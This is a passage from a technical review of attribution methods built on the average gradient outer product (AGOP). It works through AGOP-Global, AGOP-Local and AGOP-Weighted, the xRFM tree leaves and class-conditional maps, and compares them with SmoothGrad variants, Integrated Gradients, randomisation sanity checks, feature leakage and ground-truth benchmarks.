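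The theory also concerns averages over a dataset. Radhakrishnan and colleagues contrast their matrices, which describe what a network selects across all data points, with methods that explain a single data point. Applying the theory to a single prediction therefore requires a separate argument. In a fully connected network that satisfies the ansatz with $\alpha = 1$, AGOP-Weighted multiplies each partial derivative by a factor proportional to the length of the feature's column in $W$. The gradient $W^\top \delta$ already contains that column once, so the method counts the first layer's weights twice. This may still produce better maps by damping noise, but the ansatz gives no reason to expect it, and experiments would have to test it.

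Hui and colleagues justify their use of AGOP without the conjecture. They want an explanation that is stable for similar inputs and uses gradients from the whole training set, because a gradient at one input may represent a nonlinear model poorly. This argument is sounder than one based on the conjecture because it depends only on properties of the function that a user can measure.

The ansatz can still serve as a check in a fully connected network trained with weight decay on standardised features. Comparing $\text{diag}(M)$ with the diagonal of $W^\top W$ takes almost no computation, but agreement adds little information because the two matrices share the factor $W$. A feature with large weights and a small AGOP entry is worth examining, since it may matter only on rare inputs, as $x_3$ and $x_4$ do in the example of Boix-Adsera and colleagues.

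## One attribution map for the whole model

The simplest way to use $\text{diag}(M)$ as an attribution is to compute it once, store it, and show the same scores for every input. Katakam calls this AGOP-Global. For an image classifier, it gives one saliency map for the whole model. Showing it requires no further gradient computation. In a colour image, each pixel has three diagonal entries, one per colour channel, so the user has to combine them into one score, for example by adding them.

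Katakam describes the map as a diagnostic for a dataset, not an explanation of any single prediction. Akhtar and Jalwana make a case for maps of this general kind in *Rethinking Interpretation*, arguing that methods based on a single input cannot answer general questions about a model and are prone to misleading attributions. But they also object to methods that need a dataset, because the choice of dataset biases the interpretation. That objection applies to AGOP-Global, which needs a dataset too.

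### Accumulating the map during training

Katakam's algorithm collects $\text{diag}(M)$ while the network is still training:

1. Set a running total to zero for every input feature, and set a counter to zero.
2. Take the next minibatch, the small group of training images behind one update of the weights.
3. Run the network on these images and note the class with the highest logit for each.
4. If the correct-only flag is on, skip every image whose predicted class differs from its label.
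5. For each remaining image, backpropagate from the predicted class's logit to the pixels, which gives the input gradient.
6. Square each component of the gradient and add it to that feature's total. Add one to the counter.
7. Let the optimiser update the weights, then return to step 2.
8. After the last minibatch, divide the totals by the counter and save the result.

Step 5 does not interfere with training because it differentiates a logit with respect to the pixels, while training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights.

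Step 7 is a problem because the weights change inside the loop, so each minibatch contributes gradients from a slightly different model. The saved map is an average over all these models, which can differ from $\text{diag}(M)$ for the finished one. Suppose a linear model has the weights (2, 0) during the first half of training and (0, 1) during the second. The finished model's diagonal is (0, 1), but the accumulated diagonal is (2, 0.5), which ranks the first feature highest even though the finished model ignores it.

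Real networks can change in this way even after they fit their training data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes from trucks using 553 photographs, 500 of them showing aeroplanes. The colour of a small star in the upper left corner of each image indicated the class. The network soon reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images but only about 80% on test images. As training continued, the star's pixels gained weight in the AGOP, and test accuracy rose to 99.38%. A map accumulated from the start of training would mix gradients from before and after the network learned to use the star.

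The correct-only flag would not have prevented this, because the network already classified nearly all the training images correctly before it used the star. The flag also filters weakly early in training, because an untrained network choosing between two equally common classes is correct by chance about half the time, and the flag keeps the gradients from those guesses. Over many passes through the data, the flag also gives easy images more weight. An image the network gets right in 90 of 100 passes counts nine times as much as one it gets right in 10.

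The effect of the mixing on Katakam's own maps depends on whether the totals restart at each epoch (a full pass through the training data). The published algorithm shows only one pass and doesn't specify whether they restart, but the networks for the small synthetic images of the XAI-TRIS benchmark were trained for 100 epochs. If the totals restart, the last epoch should give nearly the same map as the finished network, because the training schedule reduces the step size towards zero and the weights hardly change by then. Otherwise, the map covers all of training.

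Katakam saved a snapshot of the map every 100 updates and reports that its quality kept improving up to epoch 100, although accuracy levelled off between epochs 70 and 85. The network may have continued to refine which pixels it used, as in the star experiment. But if the totals never restart, some of the improvement could come from late gradients diluting the early ones.

A pass over the data with fixed weights avoids these problems. Katakam did this for CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of rendered scenes, using the weights from epoch 31, which had the best validation accuracy. Katakam's claim that the main findings carry over from XAI-TRIS to CLEVR-XAI therefore relies on comparing maps made by two different procedures. The tabular method in Katakam's other paper also works from a saved model, and Hui and colleagues restored their networks' best weights before computing the matrix.

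A fixed pass also takes less computation than accumulating gradients during training. Katakam reports 11 to 20 milliseconds per gradient for the CLEVR-XAI network, so its 3,962 training images would take roughly 45 to 80 seconds. Accumulating over 100 epochs takes up to 100 times as many gradients. A fixed pass also lets the user turn off the random image changes often used in training. If the training software randomly flips images left to right, for example, the accumulated map blends the true map with its mirror image.

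### Shortcuts in image classifiers

A single map is most useful when a model relies on something that appears in the same place in every image. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built or found several such cases. They plotted two kinds of map, which should look alike if their conjecture is correct. One is the diagonal of the first layer's neural feature matrix, which comes from the weights. The other, AGOP-Global, is the diagonal of the AGOP matrix.

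Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network on 50,000 images of 32 by 64 pixels, each joining a CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten MNIST digit. The trained network's weight map highlighted the digit half of the image. The AGOP matrix had a correlation of 0.85 with the neural feature matrix, which they take as confirmation that the output is most sensitive to the digit's pixels. They consider this an example of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to use the simplest feature available even when others are equally informative.

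In another experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 1,000 images of aeroplanes and trucks, again with a star in the corner, gold for trucks and black for aeroplanes. The star fits in a box of 7 by 8 pixels, about 0.6% of the image. Both maps highlighted it, and the researchers concluded from the maps that the network relied on the star alone. Swapping the star's colour in test images would be a more direct check, since a network that used only the star would then get nearly every image wrong.

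The lipstick experiment included such a check. A network trained on 40,000 photographs from CelebA recognised whether a person wore lipstick with 90.79% accuracy. Both maps unexpectedly highlighted the eyes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues then replaced the lips in every test image with those of one person, and accuracy fell by only 3.66%. When they replaced the eyes instead, using a mask taken from the AGOP diagonal, accuracy fell by 27.22%. A plausible reason is that people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too.

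This is better evidence than the map alone, because replacing the eyes is a large change, whereas a diagonal entry measures only sensitivity to tiny ones. The comparison is still imperfect, because the eye mask contains the pixels with the highest AGOP scores while the lip mask just covers the lips, and no random region of the same size serves as a control. If the reported drop is in percentage points, accuracy is still about 64% after the eyes are replaced. The paper calls this slightly above chance, but guessing would get 50% on a balanced test set, so the network probably used other information besides the eyes. The paper also says the network has five hidden layers in one place and two in another.

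Radhakrishnan and colleagues used retraining to test a map computed from a network's weights rather than from AGOP. On several CelebA tasks, they kept the 2% of pixel values with the largest diagonal entries in the weight-based matrix (553 of 27,648), masked the rest, and trained new networks of the same design on the masked images. Accuracy rose consistently in many settings, so the selected pixels held enough information for those tasks. But the retrained networks are different models, so the result doesn't show that the original networks made no use of the other 98%. The experiment also supports AGOP only to the extent that the AGOP map agrees with the weight-based one.

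| Experiment | Source of the map | Test of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs joined to digits | Weights, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two matrices | None |
| Star on 1,000 images | Weights and AGOP | None |
| Lipstick | Weights and AGOP; eye mask from AGOP | Replacing the lips or the eyes |
| Top 2% of pixel values | Weights | Retraining on masked images |

The first-layer weight map and the AGOP map can differ. To show the value of feature learning, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two networks to detect glasses, one with its first layer frozen at random values. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the fully trained network made far fewer errors on test images, and its weight map showed the shape of glasses. The frozen network's weight map could not change during training, so it contains no information about what that network learned. The AGOP map, $\text{diag}(M)$,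 would still describe the frozen network, because the later layers can make the output more sensitive to some pixels than to others. This makes the AGOP map safer for attribution.

### One map per branch of a tree

Beaglehole and colleagues designed xRFM, their model for tabular data, to learn different features for different parts of a dataset. Its attributions lie between one map for everything and one map for each input. The method first divides the data:

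1. Fit a recursive feature machine for one round on a random subsample.
2. Find the top eigenvector of its AGOP matrix, the direction of greatest sensitivity.
3. Measure how far each row of the table lies along this direction, and split the data at the median.
4. Repeat the process in each half until every part, called a leaf, is small enough. The usual limit is 60,000 rows.

It then trains a separate recursive feature machine on each leaf, each with its own AGOP. A new row follows the splits down to one leaf. That leaf's model makes the prediction, and the diagonal of its AGOP gives the attribution.

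Beaglehole and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a synthetic function whose relevant features depend on the sign of $x_0$:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} |x_0|\,(x_1 + x_3 + x_5) & \text{if } x_0 > 0, \\ -|x_0|\,(x_9 + x_{11} + x_{13}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All the features are independent standard normal variables. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_0$ when $x_0$ is positive and zero otherwise, so its mean square is 1/2 over the whole dataset and 1 over the positive half. The derivative with respect to $x_0$ is a sum of three standard normal variables, with a mean square of 3. The exact diagonals are:

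| Data | $x_0$ | $x_1, x_3, x_5$ (each) | $x_9, x_{11}, x_{13}$ (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_0 > 0$ | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_0 \le 0$ | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal of the overall AGOP makes all seven features look relevant to every input, although each prediction depends on only four. The tree separates the two cases at its first split because the top eigenvector is the $x_0$ axis, with an eigenvalue of 3 against 1.5 for the next direction, and the median of $x_0$ is 0, where the function switches.

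This example suits the method unusually well. If the function switched at $x_0 = 1$ instead, the method would still split at the median, and about a third of the rows in the upper leaf would follow one rule and the rest the other. The most sensitive direction also may not separate the cases. Adding $2x_2$ to the function gives a top eigenvector with no $x_0$ component, so the first split would leave both cases mixed in each half.

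On real data, the number of maps depends on the number of rows. The California housing dataset has fewer than 50,000, so xRFM did not split it, and the high score for longitude comes from a single AGOP diagonal for the whole dataset. Latitude and average occupancy also scored highly. The diagonal does not record whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, so the conclusion that prices rise towards the west depends on knowing where the coast is.

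The New York taxi dataset, used to predict the tip in dollars, was large enough to split into leaves, and Beaglehole and colleagues plotted the AGOP matrices of three of them. The pickup location was important in one leaf and less so in another. The relationship between the fare code and a transit tax also varied. Their off-diagonal entry was neutral or positive in two leaves but negative in the third, where raising one feature had the opposite effect from raising the other. In a dataset for predicting which tree species dominates a patch of forest, the leaves generally showed the same pattern, with elevation and the distances to roads and past fires as the most important features, so one map would have been enough.

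These findings are plausible, but nobody has tested them the way the lipstick map was tested. Each leaf also has its own separately fitted model, so the diagonals can differ because of how each model was tuned as well as the data. Two nearly identical taxi rides can get different attributions if they fall on opposite sides of a split.

### When one map is not enough

Anyone can make separate maps for a single trained network too, by dividing the inputs into groups and computing the matrix for each. If group $k$ contains a share $p_k$ of the inputs and has the AGOP matrix $M_k$, then

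$$M = \sum_k p_k M_k.$$

The global map is thus a weighted average of the group maps. It represents them well if they are similar, but if they differ, it may not resemble any of them.

A single map fails most clearly when objects move. Suppose a four-pixel shape can appear anywhere on an 8 by 8 grid, and the logit has slope $a$ for the four pixels under the shape and zero for the others. Ignoring the edges, the shape covers any given pixel in 4/64 of the images, so every diagonal entry is $a^2/16$. The map is flat, even though the network uses only four pixels in each image. On a real grid, the shape can cover a central pixel from more positions than a corner pixel, so the map would be brighter in the middle only because the shape covers those pixels more often. Katakam's benchmark includes a task with shapes that move and rotate, and AGOP-Global scored only slightly better than a random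 map on it.

The successful demonstrations avoided this problem because their images were aligned. The star was always in the same corner, and the faces in CelebA are cropped so that the eyes fall in roughly the same place. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found that networks trained on photographs of house numbers learned to select the central digit, the one they had to identify. Grouping helps little when objects can be anywhere, because each position would need a separate group.

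Features that matter only for a rare subgroup can also get a low score, even when they are in a fixed place. If the model relies on a feature with slope $a$ for only 1% of inputs, that feature's entry is $0.01a^2$. To score as high as a feature that the model uses for everyone, it needs a slope ten times as large. A lending model could use one column of the table to decide every application from recent immigrants, and that column might still rank near the bottom. The correct-only flag makes this worse if the model is less accurate on the subgroup, because it removes a larger share of the subgroup's gradients.

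*Learning gradients on manifolds* (2010) raises a related concern about classification. The gradient of a two-class predictor is often large only near the boundary between the classes, where there may be few data points, so a direction that is important for telling the classes apart can have a small mean squared derivative. The paper proposes other ways to measure the size of the gradient, such as its maximum, but reports almost identical results in practice. An implementation could still store each feature's largest squared derivative next to the mean. A feature with a low mean and a high maximum needs a closer look, because it may matter to a small group or may just have a noisy gradient.

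### Class-conditional maps

Classes can also rely on different features, and Katakam lists class-conditional versions of AGOP as future work. The most direct version groups the inputs by predicted class. If the model assigns $n_c$ inputs to class $c$, the matrix for that class is

$$M^{(c)} = \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i:\, \hat{y}_i = c} \nabla f_c(x_i) \, \nabla f_c(x_i)^\top,$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted class of input $i$. Katakam's algorithm already computes these gradients, so it would only need a separate total and counter for each class. For a network with 1,000 classes and colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the diagonals would take about 600 megabytes.

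For example, suppose a model has ten equally common classes, and each class's logit is twice the value of a feature unique to that class. Centring subtracts the average logit, which leaves each class's logit with a slope of 1.8 for its own feature and −0.2 for each of the other nine. The class map's entries are the squares of these slopes, 3.24 for the class's own feature and 0.04 for each of the others. The global map gives all ten features the same score, 0.36, so it doesn't show which class uses which feature.

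Centring the logits matters a great deal when there are few classes. With two classes, $A$ and $B$, and the logits $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, the model chooses between the classes by comparing $x_1$ with $x_2$, so both features matter equally to every decision. The raw class maps are (4, 0) and (0, 4), which make each class appear to depend on a different feature. The centred logits are $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$, and both class maps become (1, 1).

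One could instead differentiate the logit of class $c$ at every input, including those that the model assigns to other classes. The resulting map also covers evidence against the class. With two classes and centred logits, both classes get the same map, because one logit is the negative of the other. The sum of the per-class matrices is the all-outputs version of AGOP, which *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) uses to learn features for all classes at once. For attribution, keeping the per-class matrices separate would be more useful.

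The map for a rare class will be noisier than the global one because there are few gradients to average. Class maps are also useful only when the evidence for the class stays in one place. Dogs can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a classifier's map for "dog" would be about as diffuse as its map for all classes together.

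## Attribution for a single input: the local and weighted variants

A map for a whole class cannot follow a dog around a photograph, but a map computed from one photograph can. AGOP-Local, as Katakam calls it, applies the AGOP formula to a dataset that contains only the input we want to explain. The average then has a single term:

$$M = g g^\top, \qquad M_{jj} = g_j^2.$$

Squaring keeps non-negative numbers in order, so this diagonal ranks the features exactly as the absolute gradient does.

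Katakam uses $|g_j|$ instead of $g_j^2$ to match standard saliency code, so AGOP-Local is the same as the absolute gradient. This shared formula guarantees the identical scores that Katakam presents as experimental confirmation of the equivalence. Squaring would change the proportions. For the gradient (4, −3), it would raise the first feature's share of the total from 57% to 64%.

Katakam also states that both versions rank the pixels in the same order. This is true for grey images but can fail for colour images, where a pixel's score is a sum over three channels. For example, pixels with derivatives (1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0) score 3 and 2 with absolute values, but 3 and 4 with squares.

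### Averaging over a neighbourhood

AGOP can also average over the inputs near the one we want to explain. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of an input. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each derivative first:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left( \frac{\partial f_c(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_j} \right)^2.$$

SmoothGrad-Squared is the AGOP diagonal for a dataset made of the noisy copies of the input, with the class held fixed. VarGrad, one of the methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), takes the variance of the same derivatives. This is the diagonal we get if we first subtract the mean gradient from each gradient. Since a mean square is the variance plus the squared mean, SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad.

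The earlier model $x_1^2 - 3x_2$ illustrates the difference. At the input (2, 1), with noise of standard deviation 0.5, the derivative for $x_1$ has mean 4 and variance 1, while the derivative for $x_2$ is always −3. SmoothGrad-Squared gives scores of 17 and 9, and VarGrad gives 1 and 0. VarGrad misses $x_2$ completely because its effect is linear. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) proves that, for smooth functions, VarGrad doesn't depend on the gradient itself, only on higher derivatives. For small noise it is approximately

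$$\sigma^2 \sum_k \left( \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_j \, \partial x_k} \right)^2,$$

so it measures how quickly the slope changes around the input.

Squaring also keeps ripples that ordinary SmoothGrad removes. For the earlier ripple $0.1 \sin(100 x_4)$ and noise of standard deviation 0.15, the positive and negative slopes cancel almost completely in SmoothGrad, but SmoothGrad-Squared gives $x_4$ a score of 50, the same as its entry in the global diagonal. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) attributes a pervasive bias towards certain frequencies to the use of gradients. It also finds that the choice of noise level can make explanations inconsistent, and proposes a way to set a standard level.

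Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, provide the best evidence for the squared version. They describe SmoothGrad-Squared as unpublished, although it was the default in the public SmoothGrad code. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has three steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method.
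2. Replace the top-ranked share, from 10% to 90%, with the mean colour.
3. Train new networks on the altered images and measure their accuracy.

If a ranking is good, replacing the pixels it ranks highest should make accuracy fall quickly. On ImageNet, replacing 90% of the pixels at random lowered accuracy only from 76.68% to 63.53%. Replacing the pixels ranked highest by the gradient or Integrated Gradients lowered accuracy less than random replacement did, and SmoothGrad was no better. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, each with 15 noisy copies, lowered accuracy far more than random replacement on all three datasets.

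The poor result for the gradient probably doesn't apply to AGOP-Local. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the gradient, without adding noise, made it slightly better than random. Squaring barely affects a ranking by absolute value, so their original ranking almost certainly used signed derivatives, which puts pixels with strongly negative derivatives at the bottom. The absolute gradient should therefore also do slightly better than random. ROAR scores can also be too low for a method that traces objects precisely, because a retrained network may recognise an object from the outline of the missing pixels.

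These results favour averaging squared gradients over noisy copies of a single image, where the object stays in the same place. They don't show that averaging over different images helps. SmoothGrad-Squared would also be a natural comparison for Katakam's methods, but Katakam compared AGOP only with ordinary SmoothGrad. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) had already tested squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad on one of the two benchmarks that Katakam used.

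The neighbours could also be real data. Hui and colleagues object that independent noise produces unphysical inputs, so they test the stability of explanations on the 1% of training inputs closest to the input being explained. Averaging squared gradients over those same inputs would give a local AGOP without artificial images.

### AGOP-Weighted

Katakam's main proposal, AGOP-Weighted, combines the gradient at one input with the AGOP diagonal of the training set:

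$$a_j = |g_j| \, v_j, \qquad v_j = \sqrt{\frac{M_{jj}}{\max_k M_{kk}}}.$$

The maximum is the same for every feature, so it does not affect the ranking. Apart from that constant, the score is $\sqrt{g_j^2 \, M_{jj}}$, the geometric mean of the feature's local and global diagonal entries. For colour images, Katakam adds the scores of the three channels.

The weight is meant to suppress noise. Suppose the relevant pixels have a derivative of 1 on every image, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the background pixels have only the noise. The diagonal entries are 1.25 for relevant pixels and 0.25 for background pixels, so the weights are 1 and 0.45. If a background pixel's derivative is 1.2 on one image and a relevant pixel's is 1, the absolute gradient ranks the background pixel higher. AGOP-Weighted gives the background pixel 0.54 and the relevant pixel 1.

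When objects' positions vary from image to image, the AGOP diagonal is nearly uniform, so AGOP-Weighted returns almost the same map as the plain gradient. The weight is never greater than 1, so what Katakam describes as amplifying "consistently important pixels" only raises their scores relative to those of other pixels.

Even without noise, the weight distorts proportions. For the linear model $5x_1 + x_2$, the gradient (5, 1) describes the effect of any change exactly. AGOP-Weighted gives (5, 0.2), which raises the ratio from 5 to 1 to 25 to 1 and the share of $x_1$ in the total from 83% to 96%. AGOP-Weighted would therefore score higher on a benchmark that measures how much of the attribution falls on relevant pixels, although the ranking is the same and the proportions are less accurate.

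Katakam describes the method as bridging per-sample and global attribution "for the first time". The general idea is older, though the formula may be new. Expected Gradients, covered in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the training data, so each input's scores already depend on the dataset. In *Distilled Gradient Aggregation* (2022), Jeon, Jeong and Choi also set out to combine local and global attribution, but by "global" they meant exploring beyond a single point in the input space. Their method adds up attributions from a series of increasingly masked copies of the same image.

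### Rare but decisive features

The weight can also hide important features. Suppose feature A has a derivative of 1 on every input, and feature B has a derivative of 1 on one input in 1,000 and 0 on the rest. Their diagonal entries are 1 and 0.001, so their weights are 1 and $\sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.032$. On an input where B's derivative is 1, the output is equally sensitive to both features, but B's score is only about 3% of A's.

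To match A's score on that input, B needs a derivative of 1 under the absolute gradient, about 5.6 under AGOP-Weighted, and about 32 under AGOP-Global. AGOP-Weighted is therefore a compromise between the other two, but it can fail the people who most need an explanation. In the earlier example of a lending model that uses one column only for recent immigrants, suppose they are 1% of applicants. If an immigrant asked why the bank refused the loan, that column would score only a tenth as much as a column with the same slope for everyone.

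Dividing by $\sqrt{M_{jj}}$ instead of multiplying would have the opposite effect. On the rare input, B would score about 32 and A 1, which shows that the model's sensitivity to B is unusual there. In the tabular paper, Katakam rejects the full-matrix version, which multiplies the gradient by $M^{-1}$, because it treats signal and noise equally. The concern is justified, since an irrelevant pixel whose gradient spikes on one image in 1,000 has the same diagonal entry as B. For the same reason, the weight in AGOP-Weighted does not show whether it is removing noise or a decisive feature. A user can find out by changing the feature substantially and checking whether the output changes.

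### Comparison with other gradient methods

The table applies the main methods to $x_1^2 - 3x_2$ at the input (2, 1). It assumes standard normal training data, so $\text{diag}(M) = (4, 9)$, and a baseline of (0, 0). The output rises by 1 from the baseline to the input. The units column shows how converting a feature from metres to centimetres changes its score relative to the other features' scores.

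| Method | Scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Sum equals change in output | Baseline | Effect of unit change | Gradient passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gradient (AGOP-Local) | 4, 3 | No | None | Divided by 100 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 17, 9 | No | None | Divided by 10,000 | One per noisy copy |
| AGOP-Weighted | 2.67, 3 | No | None | Divided by 10,000 | 1, after a pass over the dataset |
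| Gradient times input | 8, −3 | Only for linear models | Zero, implicitly | None | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4, −3 | Yes | Chosen by the user | None | 20 to 300 |

AGOP-Weighted ranks $x_2$ first because $x_2$ has the larger slope on average, even though the output is more sensitive to $x_1$ at this input. Unlike the last two methods, it doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

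Katakam counts the lack of a baseline as an advantage over Integrated Gradients. Omitting the baseline avoids a choice that has no principled answer, but AGOP-Weighted needs a dataset instead, and a different dataset gives different weights. Its attributions also depend on the features' units, because the gradient and the weight each shrink by a factor of 100 when a feature is converted from metres to centimetres. Standardising the features removes this dependence.

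Saturation also remains a problem, since multiplying a zero gradient by any weight still gives zero. For the earlier function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, SmoothGrad-Squared gives a score of 0.16 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, because 16% of the noisy copies fall below $x = 1$, where the gradient is 1. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the score is nearly 0.

AGOP-Weighted is only partly class-specific. The user can take the gradient for any class, but the weights pool gradients of the predicted classes over the whole training set. Suppose the model uses one feature only for a class that makes up 1% of its predictions, and uses another feature, with equally large gradients, for every class. The first feature gets a tenth of the weight of the second. Replacing $M$ with the class matrix $M^{(c)}$ from the previous section would solve this.

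AGOP-Weighted is faster than Integrated Gradients. Katakam writes in the conclusion that AGOP-Weighted beats Integrated Gradients "at the same 1× inference cost", but the paper lists Integrated Gradients at 50 passes. Batching removes much of the difference in running time on a tiny network, where AGOP-Weighted took 1.0 milliseconds per image and Integrated Gradients took 2.4. On ResNet-18, a larger network, they took about 19 and 132 milliseconds.

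### Dropping the local gradient

Hui and colleagues use AGOP for single inputs in a different way. Their explanation is the direction

$$e(x) \propto M^{1/2} (x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average input. It depends on how the input differs from the average and on the gradients of the whole training set, and doesn't use the gradient at $x$ separately.

The motivating example is the model $x_1 - x_2$ at the input (1, −1). Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of 1, which correctly divides the output of 2 between them. But if the scores are used as a direction for changing the input, moving along (1, 1) leaves the output the same. The AGOP explanation points along (1, −1), the direction that changes the output most.

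On El Niño forecasts, Hui and colleagues compared this method with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. AGOP scored highest on reproducing the prediction, stability across similar inputs, and smoothness across the map. The gradient scored highest on sensitivity, which it maximises by definition. AGOP's stability score also follows largely from its definition, because its explanation is a linear function of the input before scaling to length one. Similar inputs therefore usually have similar explanations.

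### Sanity checks with random weights

An explanation can look convincing and be stable but contain little information about the network. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this problem. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and measures how much the saliency maps change. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it fits more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method's maps hardly differ in these tests, they cannot help anyone debug a model.

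The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative signals during backpropagation, gave nearly the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the scores kept their signs. With signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps stayed similar when the signs were removed, and a bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights.

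Adebayo and colleagues blame the multiplication by the input. When they multiplied an image by random vectors instead of gradients, the products still resembled each other because the image dominated them.

There was some dispute over this. An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. A reply, *A Note about* (2018), printed the sum of the raw scores under each Integrated Gradients map as the layers were randomized. That sum tracks the change in the logit, but the usual rescaling of heatmaps hides it. Adebayo and colleagues answered in the later paper that such properties do not affect how people perceive the heatmap. Sarpong and Commey now list both Integrated Gradients and gradient times input as passing,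 which fits the results for signed maps but not for unsigned ones. They caution that the outcome depends on the implementation, network and dataset.

AGOP-Weighted multiplies the gradient by a stored map, so its result on the randomisation test should depend on whether we recompute $M$. If we recompute $M$ after randomising the network's weights, both factors change and the method will probably pass, as the gradient does. If we keep the $M$ that Katakam's code saved during training, the weights $v_j$ stay fixed, as the image does in gradient times input.

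A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the gradients before and after randomisation are independent Gaussian noise. The logarithm of a score is $\log |g_j| + \log v_j$, and the first term has a variance of $\pi^2/8 \approx 1.23$. The correlation between the logarithms of the two maps is then

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\log v)}{\text{Var}(\log v) + 1.23}.$$

If $\log v$ has a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.45, even though the gradients are unrelated. If its variance is 0.1, the correlation is only about 0.08. Outside the test, a developer who retrains a model but keeps the old file would get maps that partly describe the old model.

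Hui and colleagues' explanation may be more vulnerable because it multiplies the input itself by a matrix. If a random network had an $M$ close to a multiple of the identity, the explanation would be the input minus its average. Neither Katakam nor Hui and colleagues report a randomisation test. Katakam's tabular paper does cite the one by Adebayo and colleagues, and Hui and colleagues discuss randomisation as a criterion in earlier work.

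### Feature leakage

A map that passes a randomisation test depends on the network's weights, but it may still mark the wrong features. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), Shah, Jain and Netrapalli used a modified version of ROAR to test whether gradient maps mark the right ones. They trained one set of networks on only the pixels with the largest absolute gradients and another on only those with the smallest. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the first set should be more accurate.

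This was true for simple networks on photographs of house numbers. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the reverse was true whenever the networks saw less than 40% of the pixels. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations (small changes designed to cause mistakes) had much more informative gradients.

To find out why, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, in which each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in a randomly chosen half, top or bottom, and a meaningless square pattern in the other. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction, yet the gradients highlighted both halves. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They concluded that the gradient for one image also marks places where other images have their informative features, an effect they call feature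 leakage.

They proved that this happens in a simplified version, for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In each input, the class signal is in one block chosen at random from the first $d/2$, and never in the other $d/2$. The gradient of the classifier they analyse has the same size on each of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero on the rest.

The gradient is a valid measure of sensitivity. The network has to respond to a digit in either half, so it can be sensitive to small changes in the half that currently contains the pattern. But the map would mislead someone who reads it as the reason for this prediction.

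AGOP-Weighted cannot remove this leakage. In the simplified dataset with ten blocks of one feature each, five features could contain the signal. Their gradients are equal on every input, so they have equal diagonal entries and equal weights. The one that does contain the signal gets 20% of the attribution, with or without the weighting. In this noise-free example, gradient times input gives it 100%, because the other features are zero. In BlockMNIST the pattern's pixels are not zero, so multiplying by the input would not be enough to remove the leakage.

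Averaging over the training set makes the problem harder to fix, because $\text{diag}(M)$ depends on where other images have their features. If the digit were at the top in 90% of images, the top half would have larger weights, and AGOP-Weighted would emphasize the wrong half in the remaining 10%. SmoothGrad-Squared avoids this bias because its copies all come from the image being explained, but it could still average the leaked gradients.

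Katakam did not test AGOP-Weighted on BlockMNIST, though this would be easy because the data and code are public. The most informative test would vary how often the digit is at the top and report the share of attribution on the digit, separately for images with the digit in the common position and in the rare position.

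## Tests on images where the relevant pixels are known

Katakam tested the AGOP methods on two benchmarks, XAI-TRIS and CLEVR-XAI, which provide ground-truth masks marking the pixels known to carry the information about the class. In the synthetic images of XAI-TRIS, the AGOP maps do well when the relevant pixels are always in the same place. The published numbers do not support Katakam's conclusion that the findings also hold for the rendered scenes of CLEVR-XAI.

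### How the tests score a map

The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the mask. A method's score is the share of images where it does. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) used this test on a large scale.

Mean intersection over union (mIoU) compares areas. A cutoff turns the saliency map into a set $A$ of marked pixels, and each image's score is

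$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|A \cup G|},$$

where $G$ is the mask. If the mask has four pixels and the map marks six, three of them correctly, the score is 3/(4 + 6 − 3) ≈ 0.43. The mIoU is the average over all images.

The third measure, which Katakam calls Energy-GT, is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask. For random scores, which the tests include for comparison, this share should equal the fraction of the image that the mask covers.

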